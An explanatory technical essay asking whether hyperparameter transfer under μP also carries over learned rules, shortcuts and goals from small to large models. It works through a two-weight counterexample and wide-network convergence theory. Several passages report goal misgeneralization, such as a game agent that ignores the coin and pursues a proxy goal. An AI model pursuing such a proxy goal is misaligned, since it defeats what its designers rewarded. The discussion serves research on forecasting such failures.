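# Whether hyperparameter transfer across model scale implies transfer of learned goals and inductive biases

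## What can be the same in a small model and a large one

Hyperparameter transfer is the practice of finding good training settings on a small neural network and reusing them on a much larger one. Developers of large language models want it because trying out settings at full size costs too much. The setting is usually the learning rate, and under some ways of enlarging a network, the best learning rate barely changes as the network grows. This raises the question of whether a small model and a large one that respond to a training setting in the same way also learn the same things from the same data, including the same mistakes and, in systems that act, the same goals. The question involves several kinds of similarity, which need to be distinguished before any evidence can help answer it.

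### Learning rate, width and depth

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the training program runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones), works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. This is gradient descent, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move per step. Training ends before the loss has come down if the rate is too low, but if it is too high, each step overshoots and the loss can grow without limit (divergence). The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose before training, whereas the weights are found by training.

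Networks grow mainly in width, the number of units in each layer, and depth, the number of layers. Width causes most of the trouble with learning rates. Each unit adds up weighted signals from all *n* units of the layer below, and one training step changes all *n* of those weights. Because these changes all serve to lower the same loss, their effects on the unit tend to add up rather than cancel. Kalra and Barkeshli explain in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) that this makes the change in the unit's value grow in proportion to *n*, unless the learning rate shrinks as 1/*n*. As a result, a learning rate that suits a narrow network is too high for a wide one.

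A network's parameterization is the rule for how its initial weights, multipliers and learning rates change as it grows. The standard parameterization chooses initial weights that keep signals at a sensible size before training, and uses one learning rate for every layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this parameterization in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by training a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest network, if training did not diverge.

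Lowering the shared learning rate does not fix this, because some layers do not have the problem. In a language model, the embedding is a table that turns each word into a list of numbers, which involves no sum over the width. A learning rate low enough to keep the other layers stable leaves the embeddings of a very wide model almost untrained.

Maximal update parameterization, or μP, sets the initial weights and learning rate for each kind of layer so that every layer's signals change at each step by an amount that neither vanishes nor explodes as width grows. For Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, the learning rate of the hidden and output weights is inversely proportional to width, the learning rate of the embeddings stays constant, and the output weights start smaller than usual. Under μP, the photograph network had the same best learning rate at widths 128 and 8,192.

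*Tensor Programs V* uses an analogy to explain why the optimum stays stable under the right scaling rules. Suppose someone adds up *n* random numbers that average zero, multiplies the sum by *c*, and looks for the *c* that gives the best value of some fixed score. The sum grows like √*n*, so the best *c* shrinks as *n* grows. If *c* is written as α/√*n*, the best α approaches a fixed value instead. Whether an optimum is stable therefore depends partly on the units used to express it. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that anyone who has fitted a formula for how the best learning rate changes with model size can redefine the rate so that the change approximately disappears. This redefinition leaves every trained network the same, so the resulting stability is not evidence of what the networks learned. μP does more than change units, since it alters how fast the layers learn relative to one another,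 but the same caution applies to inferring much from a stable optimum.

### Tuning a small model and copying its settings

Yang and colleagues built a tuning procedure on μP in which one writes the large model in μP, tunes a version of it that is smaller in width, depth or both, and copies the tuned settings to the large model without further search.

Their first large demonstration used BERT, a language model from Google. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and copied the best combination to versions with 110 million and 350 million. The search used about as much compute as one full training run of the larger version. The resulting model reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published baseline.

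The second test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The team cut the width from 4,096 to 256, which left a small model of 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller than the target. They trained it 467 times on 4 or 16 billion tokens (word fragments) each, compared with 300 billion for the target, and about a hundred of those runs diverged. They reported that this took 7% of the compute used to train the large model, though their formula gives about 6.5%. The large model ended with a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a re-run with the original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. The two runs also differed in other ways. The re-run used a different form of attention by mistake (attention is the component that lets a Transformer relate words to one another), and the team trained the new model at higher numerical precision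 after the first attempt kept diverging. No one searched for the best settings at 6.7 billion parameters, so the result shows that the copied settings were good, but not whether they were the best.

Yang and colleagues judged transfer mainly by training loss. They excluded settings used mainly to prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, and for that reason did not recommend the method for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Later work has widened the range. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), for example, transfers separate learning rates for each part of a network across both width and depth. A rival approach fits a formula for the best learning rate from many small runs and extrapolates it. Researchers judge both approaches by loss and benchmark scores. In *How to Set the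 Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the two on models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the fitted rates gave better models than μP transfer did.

### Data that fit more than one rule

In a simple video game, an agent runs through a level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. The agent is a neural network, and training adjusts it towards whatever behaviour earned reward. In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end. An agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs right will earn the same reward on all of these levels, however many there are, so both rules fit the training data equally well.

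If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, off the direct path, the two rules call for different moves. The level is then a conflict input, which shows which rule the agent acquired. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. "Run right" is here a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in training and departs from it elsewhere. This failure is called goal misgeneralization because the agent still jumps and dodges competently in the new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Getting stuck against the first obstacle would instead be a failure of capabilities. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, since the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

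Both rules fit the training data, so the data can't determine which one a model learns. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe two sets of weights that both score well in training but behave differently at test time. Which set training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial weights. Model size could plausibly affect the outcome too. A larger network might find "coin" as easy to represent as "right", or it might not, and we can't tell which from the reward on the training levels.

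The same thing happens in ordinary classification, where a feature that predicts the label in training but not in the situations that matter later is usually called a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two cases. In the first, using the shortcut lowers the training loss. Some image classifiers for skin cancer, for example, came to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks can carry information that the photograph otherwise lacks, so a model that ignores them does worse on the training distribution. The coin game is an example of the second case, in which the shortcut and the intended rule do equally well in training. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar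 to the training data, and it reports underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

### Five kinds of agreement

A small model and a large one trained on the same data can agree in at least five respects.

| What agrees | How to check it | In the coin game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best learning rate | Train each size at many rates and find the lowest loss | One rate trains both agents best |
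| Average loss | Score both on held-out data of the training kind | Both earn the same average reward when the coin is at the right |
| Ordinary answers | Compare outputs input by input on the same data | Both make the same moves on those levels |
| Conflict answers | Compare outputs where the candidate rules differ | Both make the same moves when the coin is elsewhere |
| Goal or mechanism | Examine internal activations, or test many further conflicts | Both run right for the same reason |

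A shared best learning rate says little about the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli describe the loss near its minimum as

$$L(\nu; n) \approx L^*(n) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(n)\,(\nu - \nu^*(n))^2,$$

where ν is the logarithm of the learning rate and *n* the width. The best rate ν\*, the loss L\* at that rate and the curvature H are separate quantities, and each can change with width in its own way. Transfer requires ν\* to settle. It does not require L\* to settle, and in practice L\* keeps falling: *Tensor Programs V* reports a GPT-3-style network whose loss went on improving from width 256 to 32,768 with every setting held fixed. Its authors say plainly that they do not want the trained small model to be close, as a function, to the large one, "otherwise there is no point in training the large model to begin with". On their account the best settings converge quickly with width and the learned function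 much more slowly, and they leave the reason as an open puzzle. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) has since given the two gaps separate terms, one for how far a finite network's performance lies from the infinite-width limit and one for the penalty of reusing a small model's settings. So the people who introduced the method never claimed that the small model learns what the large one learns. Their remark doesn't establish the opposite for conflict inputs either, since a larger model could improve everywhere and still follow the same rule.

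Two models with equal loss do equally well on average, but they can still differ on individual items. Two classifiers that each get 84% of a test right could make their errors on different items and agree on only 68% of the answers. Real models tend to agree far more than that. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the items.

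Despite that agreement, the same 100 copies varied widely on conflict inputs. A crude rule, "if the second sentence uses only words from the first, it follows", works well on the training data but fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. If one ordinary test item in a thousand is a conflict input, two models can disagree on every conflict input and still match on 99.9% of the test.

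Every copy in this experiment was the same size, so it doesn't show how size affects the result. But when seeds alone can change the result this much, a difference between one small run and one large run on conflict inputs doesn't establish an effect of scale, and agreement between them may be luck. It is more useful to forecast the share of runs at each size that adopt each rule. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that claims of one medical-imaging model beating another need stronger evidence once variation between seeds is taken into account.

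Agreement on conflict inputs comes closest to agreement on goals, but models that agree on them can still have different goals, because each conflict separates only the rules that someone thought to compare. An agent that runs past the coin might be heading right, or it might be heading for the tall wall at the end of every level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first reading. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Researchers therefore compare networks' internal activations as well as their outputs, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the two kinds of measure separately. Internal and output comparisons sometimes agree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models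 Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the BERT copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences used syntax, while the rest treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words, and that the two groups occupy separate basins of the loss landscape. But this correspondence was found in those particular models, and the output scores alone would not have established it.

These gaps don't make forecasting hopeless, since evidence can raise the probability of a conclusion without guaranteeing it. There is also a reason to expect some carry-over. Under μP, with the data and the number of training steps held fixed, the whole trained function approaches a limit as width grows, so two networks close to that limit must give similar answers on any given input, including conflict inputs. But real small models may not be that close, and the usefulness of the tuning method depends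 on their not being so. It is therefore an empirical question as well as a mathematical one how much a shared best learning rate, or a correct prediction of the large model's loss from the small model's, should change a forecast of what the large model will do when the coin moves and what goal it will be pursuing.

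## An example in which the learning rate transfers and the learned rule does not

The following example, a model with two trainable weights, shows that a stable best learning rate does not imply a stable learned rule. It is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Two features that always agree

The model receives a shortcut *s* and a core feature *c*, the one its designers want it to use. Each is either +1 or −1. In terms of the coin game, *s* could stand for "the level continues to the right" and *c* for "the coin is to the right", with a positive output meaning "move right". In training, both features are always +1 and the target output is 1. The model is

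$$f = a\,u\,s + b\,v\,c.$$

Training adjusts *u* and *v*, which start at zero, but not the feature strengths *a* and *b*. These strengths stand for how strongly the rest of the network passes on each feature, so they may depend on the network's width *n*.

Let the loss be half the squared error, and write *e* = 1 − *f* for the error on the training example. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds η*ae* to *u* and η*be* to *v*. A feature's strength therefore counts twice, because a stronger feature makes its weight grow faster and also gives each unit of that weight more effect on the output. The training output rises by η(*a*² + *b*²)*e*, which leaves an error of

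$$e_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta K)\,e, \qquad K = a^2 + b^2.$$

After *T* steps the error is (1 − η*K*)<sup>*T*</sup>. The best learning rate is 1/*K*, which removes the whole error in one step. Above 2/*K*, the error grows with every step. *K* is the sharpness of this loss, its curvature in the steepest direction. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (Noci, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) gives the same two values for quadratic losses in general.

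To see which rule the model has learned, consider the conflict input *s* = +1, *c* = −1. Since *u* and *v* grow in the ratio *a* : *b*, the shortcut supplies a share *a*²/*K* of the training output and the core feature supplies *b*²/*K*. On the conflict input the core feature's contribution changes sign, so the trained model's output is

$$f_{\text{conflict}} = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{K}.$$

The model follows the shortcut if this value is positive and the core feature if it is negative. The learning rate does not appear in the formula. Partway through training, the output is this value multiplied by 1 − (1 − η*K*)<sup>*T*</sup>, so any learning rate low enough for training to converge gives the same sign from the first step on.

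Many other pairs of weights would fit the training data perfectly, since they only need to satisfy *au* + *bv* = 1. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) describes how gradient descent in linear problems converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the model's inductive bias. If *u* and *v* have different learning rates, gradient descent instead minimizes a weighted sum of squares, as *Robust Recovery via Implicit Bias of Discrepant Learning Rates for Double Over-parameterization* (2020) explains. With equal strengths, for example, the conflict output is 0 under a shared rate but −0.6 if *v* learns four times as fast as *u*. Because μP changes the relative learning rates of layers, it could in principle change which rule a network learns.

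### Identical loss curves and opposite answers

Suppose a narrow network has *a*² = 0.8 and *b*² = 0.2, and a wide one has *a*² = 0.2 and *b*² = 0.8. *K* is 1 in both networks, so both have a best learning rate of 1. Training is easier to follow at a rate of 0.5, which halves the error at each step.

| Step | Training output, both networks | Conflict output, narrow | Conflict output, wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
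| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.875 | +0.525 | −0.525 |
| Limit | 1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The two networks have the same loss at every learning rate, so tuning the narrow network also finds the best learning rate for the wide one. The networks give the same answers on ordinary inputs but opposite answers on the conflict input.

The difference doesn't affect the loss because the loss depends on the weights only through *au* + *bv*. Increasing *u* in proportion to *b* while decreasing *v* in proportion to *a* leaves this sum, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but it moves the conflict output towards the shortcut.

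In larger models whose output is linear in their trainable weights, training error can also stay the same while predictions on new inputs change. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact formula for how such models train, using the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. With squared loss and starting outputs of zero, the training error depends only on the kernel values among the training inputs. Predicting the answer on a new input also requires the kernel values between that input and the training inputs. In the two-weight model these values are *K* and *a*² − *b*² respectively, and *a*² − *b*² can change while *K* stays fixed.

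Published formulas for the best learning rate have the same gap. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, studied networks without nonlinearities, with *L* trainable layers and *m* training examples. As width grows, the best rate for a single step approaches

$$\eta_\infty = \frac{m}{L}\,\frac{y^\top G y}{\lVert G y\rVert^2},$$

where *y* lists the training labels and *G* holds the scaled inner products of the training inputs. For longer training of a network with one trainable layer, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, show that the limiting best rate approaches 2*m*/(λ<sub>max</sub> + λ<sub>min</sub>). The two λs are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *G* that matter for the labels, and they correspond to the patterns in the data that the network learns fastest and slowest. If there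 is only one such eigenvalue, the best rate is *m*/λ however long training lasts, which is 1/*K* in the example. No conflict input appears in either formula. These networks are not themselves cases of the reversal, however, because under μP their outputs on any given input also settle as width grows.

### The converse

The learning rate can also fail to transfer while the rule stays the same. This happens if *a*² = 0.8*n*/128 and *b*² = 0.2*n*/128, so that both strengths grow with width and keep their ratio. Then *K* = *n*/128, and the best learning rate falls from 1 at width 128 to 0.125 at width 1,024. Using a rate of 1 in the wider network would multiply the error by −7 at each step, and training would diverge. When each is trained at its own best rate, both networks give the same output on the conflict input, +0.6.

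Real parameterizations can make the best rate shrink like this. Hayou proves that under the standard parameterization, the best rate for one step in his linear networks tends to zero as width grows, and in his experiments it fell roughly as 1/*n*. So a learning rate's failure to transfer is not by itself evidence that the small and large models learned different rules.

### A function that converges and still changes its answer

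The reversal from +0.6 to −0.6 assumed that the feature strengths changed a great deal between the two widths. Suppose instead that they settle down as the network grows:

$$a^2 = 0.45 + \frac{12.8}{n}, \qquad b^2 = 0.55 - \frac{12.8}{n}.$$

*K* is again 1 at every width for which the formulas make sense (24 and above), and the conflict output is −0.1 + 25.6/*n*. This output is +0.1 at width 128, 0 at 256 and −0.075 at 1,024. At width 128, the model's trained output on ordinary inputs is exactly right, and its conflict output differs from the infinite-width value by 0.2, but the two values have opposite signs, so the model follows the other rule. Convergence guarantees that this gap eventually becomes small, but not that a particular small model's conflict output already has the same sign as the limit.

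The 1/*n* term has a basis in theory. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) shows that under μP-style scaling, a network's predictions, averaged over random initial weights, follow a power series in 1/width. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) starts from an expansion of the same form and derives a shift of order 1/*n* in the best hyperparameter. That shift depends only on the outputs that enter the loss. The output on a conflict input does not enter the loss, so it can have a large 1/*n* correction while the best learning rate has none, as happens here.

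In this example, fitting a 1/*n* curve to the conflict output at two small widths would give the limit exactly. But Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the leading correction describes simple tasks well, while higher-order terms appear to matter for large training sets and more realistic tasks. In those cases, a fit to very small models could get the sign of the limit wrong.

### Differences between seeds

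In the example so far, all networks of the same width give the same answer, but real ones can differ by seed, as the copies of BERT did. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that practitioners use a single network rather than an average over many. A forecast for one network must therefore allow for the scatter between runs as well as the drift in their average with width. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that this scatter is of order 1/√*n*, so it shrinks more slowly than the drift, which is of order 1/*n*. Making a network four times as wide cuts the drift to a quarter but only halves the scatter.

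Suppose first that there is no drift. The average conflict output is −0.1 at every width, and individual runs are normally distributed around it with standard deviation 1.6/√*n*. At width 64 the standard deviation is 0.2, so zero is half a standard deviation above the average, and about 31% of runs follow the shortcut. At width 1,024 zero is two standard deviations above the average, and about 2% of runs do. The last column of the table adds the drift from the previous example, which makes the average −0.1 + 25.6/*n*.

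| Width | Standard deviation | Runs following the shortcut, no drift | Runs following the shortcut, with drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.2 | 31% | 93% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 16% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 2% | 7% |

Even without drift, one run at width 64 and one at width 1,024 would follow different rules about 32% of the time, although the average preference is the same at both widths. Five runs at width 64 would not reliably reveal that preference either, because there is a 17% chance that most of them would follow the shortcut. Only repeated training runs can establish how large the scatter is in real networks.

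### How strong the preference has to be

A small model's answer has the same sign as the infinite-width answer whenever the limiting preference is larger than the finite-width error. If the limiting conflict output is *g*, the drift is *d*/*n* and the standard deviation between runs is σ/√*n*, then a forecast that allows for two standard deviations of scatter needs

$$|g| > \frac{|d|}{n} + \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

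With *g* = −0.1, *d* = 25.6 and σ = 1.6, the small model would have to be about 1,500 units wide. With *g* = −0.6 and the other values unchanged, a width of about 95 would be enough. Forecasting a weak preference therefore takes a much wider model than forecasting a strong one. The target model must also meet the condition, and it will if it is wider than the small model and these formulas hold. Trying out learning rates on the small model does not measure *g*, *d* or the scatter on conflict inputs.

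### How much the example can establish

This counterexample refutes the claim that a stable best learning rate guarantees a stable learned rule. It can't show how often real networks behave this way, because the feature strengths were free choices. Whether μP makes the corresponding strengths converge in a real network is a question for the theory of wide networks.

The example also depends on both features predicting the training labels equally well. If the training data included even a few conflict inputs labelled according to *c*, only *u* = 0 and *v* = 1/*b* would fit all the data. The feature strengths would then affect how quickly training reached that solution, but not the solution itself. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data where one of two features predicted the labels better than the other, and varied how strongly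 each appeared in the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased. Networks with nonlinear units could rely on the stronger feature even when it predicted the labels less well, and this bias increased with depth.

A linear model can still favour a shortcut for other reasons. In Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the shortcut's advantage comes from the number of training examples that contain it. They prove that linear networks learn such a feature faster, and that it keeps more influence on the output after training if the examples within each group vary enough. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on sets of photographs, and found that the shortcuts were less predictive than the intended features but better aligned with the patterns the network learns fastest. Both papers make it plausible that something like *a* and *b* helps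 determine which feature a real network uses. But these strengths are constants in the two-weight model, whereas they change during training in a network that learns features, and their final values may depend on the network's width.

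## What the theory of wide networks proves about the learned function

In the two-weight model, the conflict output could reverse between two widths because nothing tied the narrow network's feature strengths to the wide network's. Training under μP ties them together, because the trained function approaches a limit as the width grows. This convergence of the whole function, rather than the stable learning rate, is the best theoretical reason to expect a small model's preference to carry over to a large one. However, large training runs violate several of the conditions for convergence.

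### The μP scaling rules

*Tensor Programs V* sorts a network's weights by what they connect. Input weights connect the fixed-size input to the *n* units of the first layer, hidden weights connect one layer of *n* units to the next, and output weights connect the last *n* units to the fixed-size output. In the table, η is the single learning rate that people tune. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) takes plain gradient steps on a few examples at a time.

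| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of initial weights | constant | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² |
| Learning rate with SGD | η*n* | η | η/*n* |
| Learning rate with Adam | η | η/*n* | η/*n* |

Bias parameters follow the rules for input weights. Under the standard parameterization, the output weights have an initial variance of 1/*n* instead. In a Transformer, μP also divides attention scores by *d*, the dimension of the vectors that attention compares, instead of the usual √*d*.

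One gradient step is enough to see where the rules come from. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, introduced μP and explained it with a network that has two hidden layers and no nonlinearities:

$$h = Ux,\qquad z = Wh,\qquad f = V\cdot z.$$

Let the input *x* be 1, and write *e* for the error, the target minus the output. The entries of *U* have variance 1, so each of the *n* units in *h* has a value of about 1 in size, and the sum of their squares, |*h*|², is about *n*. Now take one gradient step on the hidden weights *W* alone. The step adds η*eV<sub>i</sub>h<sub>j</sub>* to the weight from unit *j* to unit *i*. When the same input passes through the network again, unit *i* of the second layer and the output have changed by

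$$\Delta z_i = \eta e V_i |h|^2 \approx \eta e\, n V_i, \qquad \Delta f = \sum_i V_i\,\Delta z_i \approx \eta e\, n |V|^2.$$

Under the standard parameterization, the output weights start at about 1/√*n* in size, so |*V*|² is about 1 and the output changes by η*en*. Preventing this requires shrinking the learning rate as 1/*n*, but then each second-layer unit changes by only about 1/√*n*. The output still changes by a constant amount because the *n* small changes all push it in the same direction. Under μP, the output weights start at about 1/*n* and |*V*|² is also about 1/*n*, so the changes in each unit and in the output both stay constant in size with η fixed.

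Suppose the error is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5 under μP and 0.5/*n* under the standard parameterization. The output changes by about 0.5 at every width under both. A typical second-layer unit, whose value is about 1, changes by about 0.5 under μP, but under the standard parameterization it changes by 0.03 at width 256 and by 0.008 at width 4,096.

The other SGD rates follow from the same kind of count. The gradient for an input weight is about 1/*n* in size, and since the input has a fixed size, no sum over the width makes up for this, so input weights need a rate of η*n*. An output weight changes in proportion to its unit's value, which is about 1, and the output adds up *n* such changes, so output weights need a rate of η/*n*. Adam rescales gradients so that every weight moves by roughly the learning rate. The right rate then depends only on how many changes add up, which is *n* for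 hidden and output weights but a fixed number for input weights.

Yang and Hu prove that, among the scaling rules they study, only μP updates every layer as much as possible while remaining stable.

These counts assume that the changes from one step line up with the signals that later pass through the layer. Kalra and Barkeshli list full alignment among the assumptions that real training does not meet. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) reports that alignment in Transformers, measured over about 2,000 batches, can fall during training but depends very little on width. This is reassuring for comparisons between widths, because a loss of alignment that affects all widths equally leaves the scaling rules intact.

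### Lazy limits and feature-learning limits

Under the standard parameterization with a 1/*n* learning rate, then, a very wide network can fit its training data while its hidden units hardly change. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. With half the squared error as the loss, training step *t* then changes the network's output on any input *x* by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta\, e_t\, K(x, x_t),$$

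where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the training input at that step, *e<sub>t</sub>* is the error on it, and *K* is the tangent kernel described earlier. The architecture and the distribution of initial weights fix *K* before training begins, and the data never change it. The neural tangent parameterization, which theorists designed for studying this regime, leads to the same kind of limit.

In a feature-learning limit, by contrast, the hidden units change by an amount that does not depend on width, and *K* changes with them. Yang and Hu prove that every scaling rule in their class leads to exactly one of the two kinds of limit, as long as training changes the function without blowing up. Their proof covers networks with tanh units or a smoothed version of ReLU, the most common nonlinearity.

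The difference appears even in a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on a single input of 1 with a target of 1. Yang and Hu show that four numbers describe this network completely in the infinite-width μP limit, and that a short formula updates them at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.25 and half the squared error as the loss, the outputs after the first three steps are 0.5, 0.773 and 0.912. If the kernel stayed at its initial value of 2, they would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The feature-learning network is closer to the target from the second step on because both layers have grown, so each step changes the output more for the same error.

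In the lazy limit, a preference between two rules that fit the data equally well comes from *K*, just as it came from the fixed strengths *a* and *b* in the two-weight model. In a feature-learning limit, training can strengthen some features relative to others, so the preference can differ. Yang and Hu compared the two limits on Word2Vec, a method that learns to represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In the feature-learning networks, the names of American cities and states separated into two groups, more clearly as width increased. The representations in the lazy limit remained essentially random. Yang and Hu also prove that pretraining a network in the lazy limit is no better than random initialization when the network gets a new output layer and is trained on a new task, even if that training adjusts every layer.

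This confounds comparisons between model sizes. In a family of models that uses the standard parameterization with a 1/*n* learning rate, the small models learn features to a noticeable degree, while the largest barely do. If the small models follow a shortcut and the large ones do not, the cause could be this decline in feature learning, which a different scaling rule might have prevented. μP keeps the amount of feature learning roughly constant across widths, so it rules out this reason for a change of preference. That gives some further support for expecting a preference to carry over across widths, but less than convergence does, because two networks can learn features at the same pace and still learn different ones.

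Some families under the standard parameterization do not drift in this way. Haas and colleagues point out that the best learning rate in practice often shrinks only as about 1/√*n*, more slowly than the theory seemed to allow, and they trace this to the loss function. With squared error, training diverges in very wide networks if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, first converts the network's raw outputs into probabilities. Haas and colleagues prove that the raw outputs can then grow without limit while the loss, the gradients and the hidden units remain stable. At a rate of 1/√*n*, the hidden layers learn features at a pace that does not depend on width, so a large model under the standard parameterization may be far from lazy. But its raw outputs grow with width, so this result does not provide a finite limit for the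 raw output on a conflict input.

Two models with the same powers of *n* can still have different limits if the constants in front of those powers differ, because the constants determine how far training moves the features from their initial values. Yang and Hu describe earlier work on a toy model in which the scale of the initial weights determined the inductive bias. Training favoured the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights when the initial scale was very large, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights when it was very small.

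These two biases can lead to opposite rules even when both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Suppose the input contains a shortcut as one feature of strength 1 and the intended rule as three features of strength 0.8, and all four always agree in training. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights spreads its weight in proportion to strength. About a third of the training output then comes from the shortcut, and the conflict output is −0.32, on the side of the intended rule. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights puts all its weight on the shortcut because it is the strongest single feature, so the conflict output is +1, on the side of the shortcut.

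The multiplier on the network's output has a closely related effect. μP does not fix such constants, and *Tensor Programs V* uses this freedom to make the μP network identical to a standard one at a chosen base width. Two families with different base widths can therefore both follow μP and approach different limits. Copying all the settings from a small model to a large one keeps the constants matched, but published models of different sizes that were tuned separately may be approaching different limits.

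### The convergence theorem

The order in which things are fixed matters for the theorem that Yang and Hu prove. First choose the number of layers, the loss, the learning rate, the number of training steps *t*, and the whole sequence of training examples with their labels. Choose any input ξ on which to test the network. Then draw the initial weights at random by the μP rules and let the width grow. With probability 1,

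$$f_t(\xi)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathring f_t(\xi)\qquad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The limit on the right is a fixed number that depends on the training sequence and on ξ, but not on the particular initial weights. Yang and Hu state the theorem for networks with one and two hidden layers, under a mild smoothness condition on the nonlinearity, and treat deeper networks by the same method in an appendix. They use one example per step for simplicity, and note that extending the theorem to larger batches is straightforward. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the theory to adaptive optimizers such as Adam and to infinite-width limits for any architecture.

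The proof treats the units of a layer as independent draws from one distribution. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is an average over the *n* units, each contributing its activation times *n* times its output weight. As *n* grows, the law of large numbers makes this average approach its expected value, which is zero before training because the two layers start out independent. The error on the first example therefore approaches a fixed number. The first training step updates every unit by the same formula, using the same error, so the units remain approximately independent draws, now from a new distribution. The same reasoning applies to each later step up to *t*.

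Deeper networks need an extra correction because training uses each hidden weight matrix to compute the output and its transpose to compute the gradient. These two uses are correlated, and Yang and Hu work out the additional terms that result.

The theorem applies to a conflict input as it does to any other fixed input. If the output on that input converges to +0.3 as width grows, then every sufficiently wide network trained on this sequence gives a positive output there, so a small model that is wide enough gives the same answer as any larger one. The same holds simultaneously for any finite list of conflict inputs. The proof also covers the distribution of activations in each layer, so the internal similarity between any two inputs converges too. This is relevant to whether networks of different widths use the same mechanism, which matching answers alone would not establish.

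The theorem requires the input to stay fixed while the width grows, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to inputs chosen after training. For example, if someone searched for an input on which a particular small model and a particular large one disagree, that input would depend on both networks and might change each time the width did.

The theorem holds for any fixed learning rate η, not only the best one. If the trained function converges at every learning rate as width grows, so does the loss, and usually so does the learning rate that minimizes it. But a stable best learning rate doesn't imply that the function has converged, as the two-weight model showed. According to *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate also settles at smaller widths than the function does, so its stability is weak evidence that a small model is wide enough to forecast a conflict answer.

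### Conditions that real training breaks

The theory requires the number of training steps to stay fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu defended this choice by citing evidence that, on a fixed computing budget, it is better to train a larger model for a shorter time. But developers now commonly increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters. Kalra and Barkeshli note that practical runs are closer to the opposite limit, in which the number of steps is large compared with the width. BERT-large, for example, is about a thousand units wide, and a full training run takes a million steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so small departures from the infinite-width path can accumulate or grow. A theorem for a fixed number of steps does not bound the total departure when the number of steps increases with the width.

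Small models also often train for fewer steps than the large ones they stand in for. In the BERT demonstration described earlier, the small model trained for 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as the large model. The theorem applies to networks trained for the same number of steps on the same examples, so it does not imply that these two models would learn the same function, even at infinite width.

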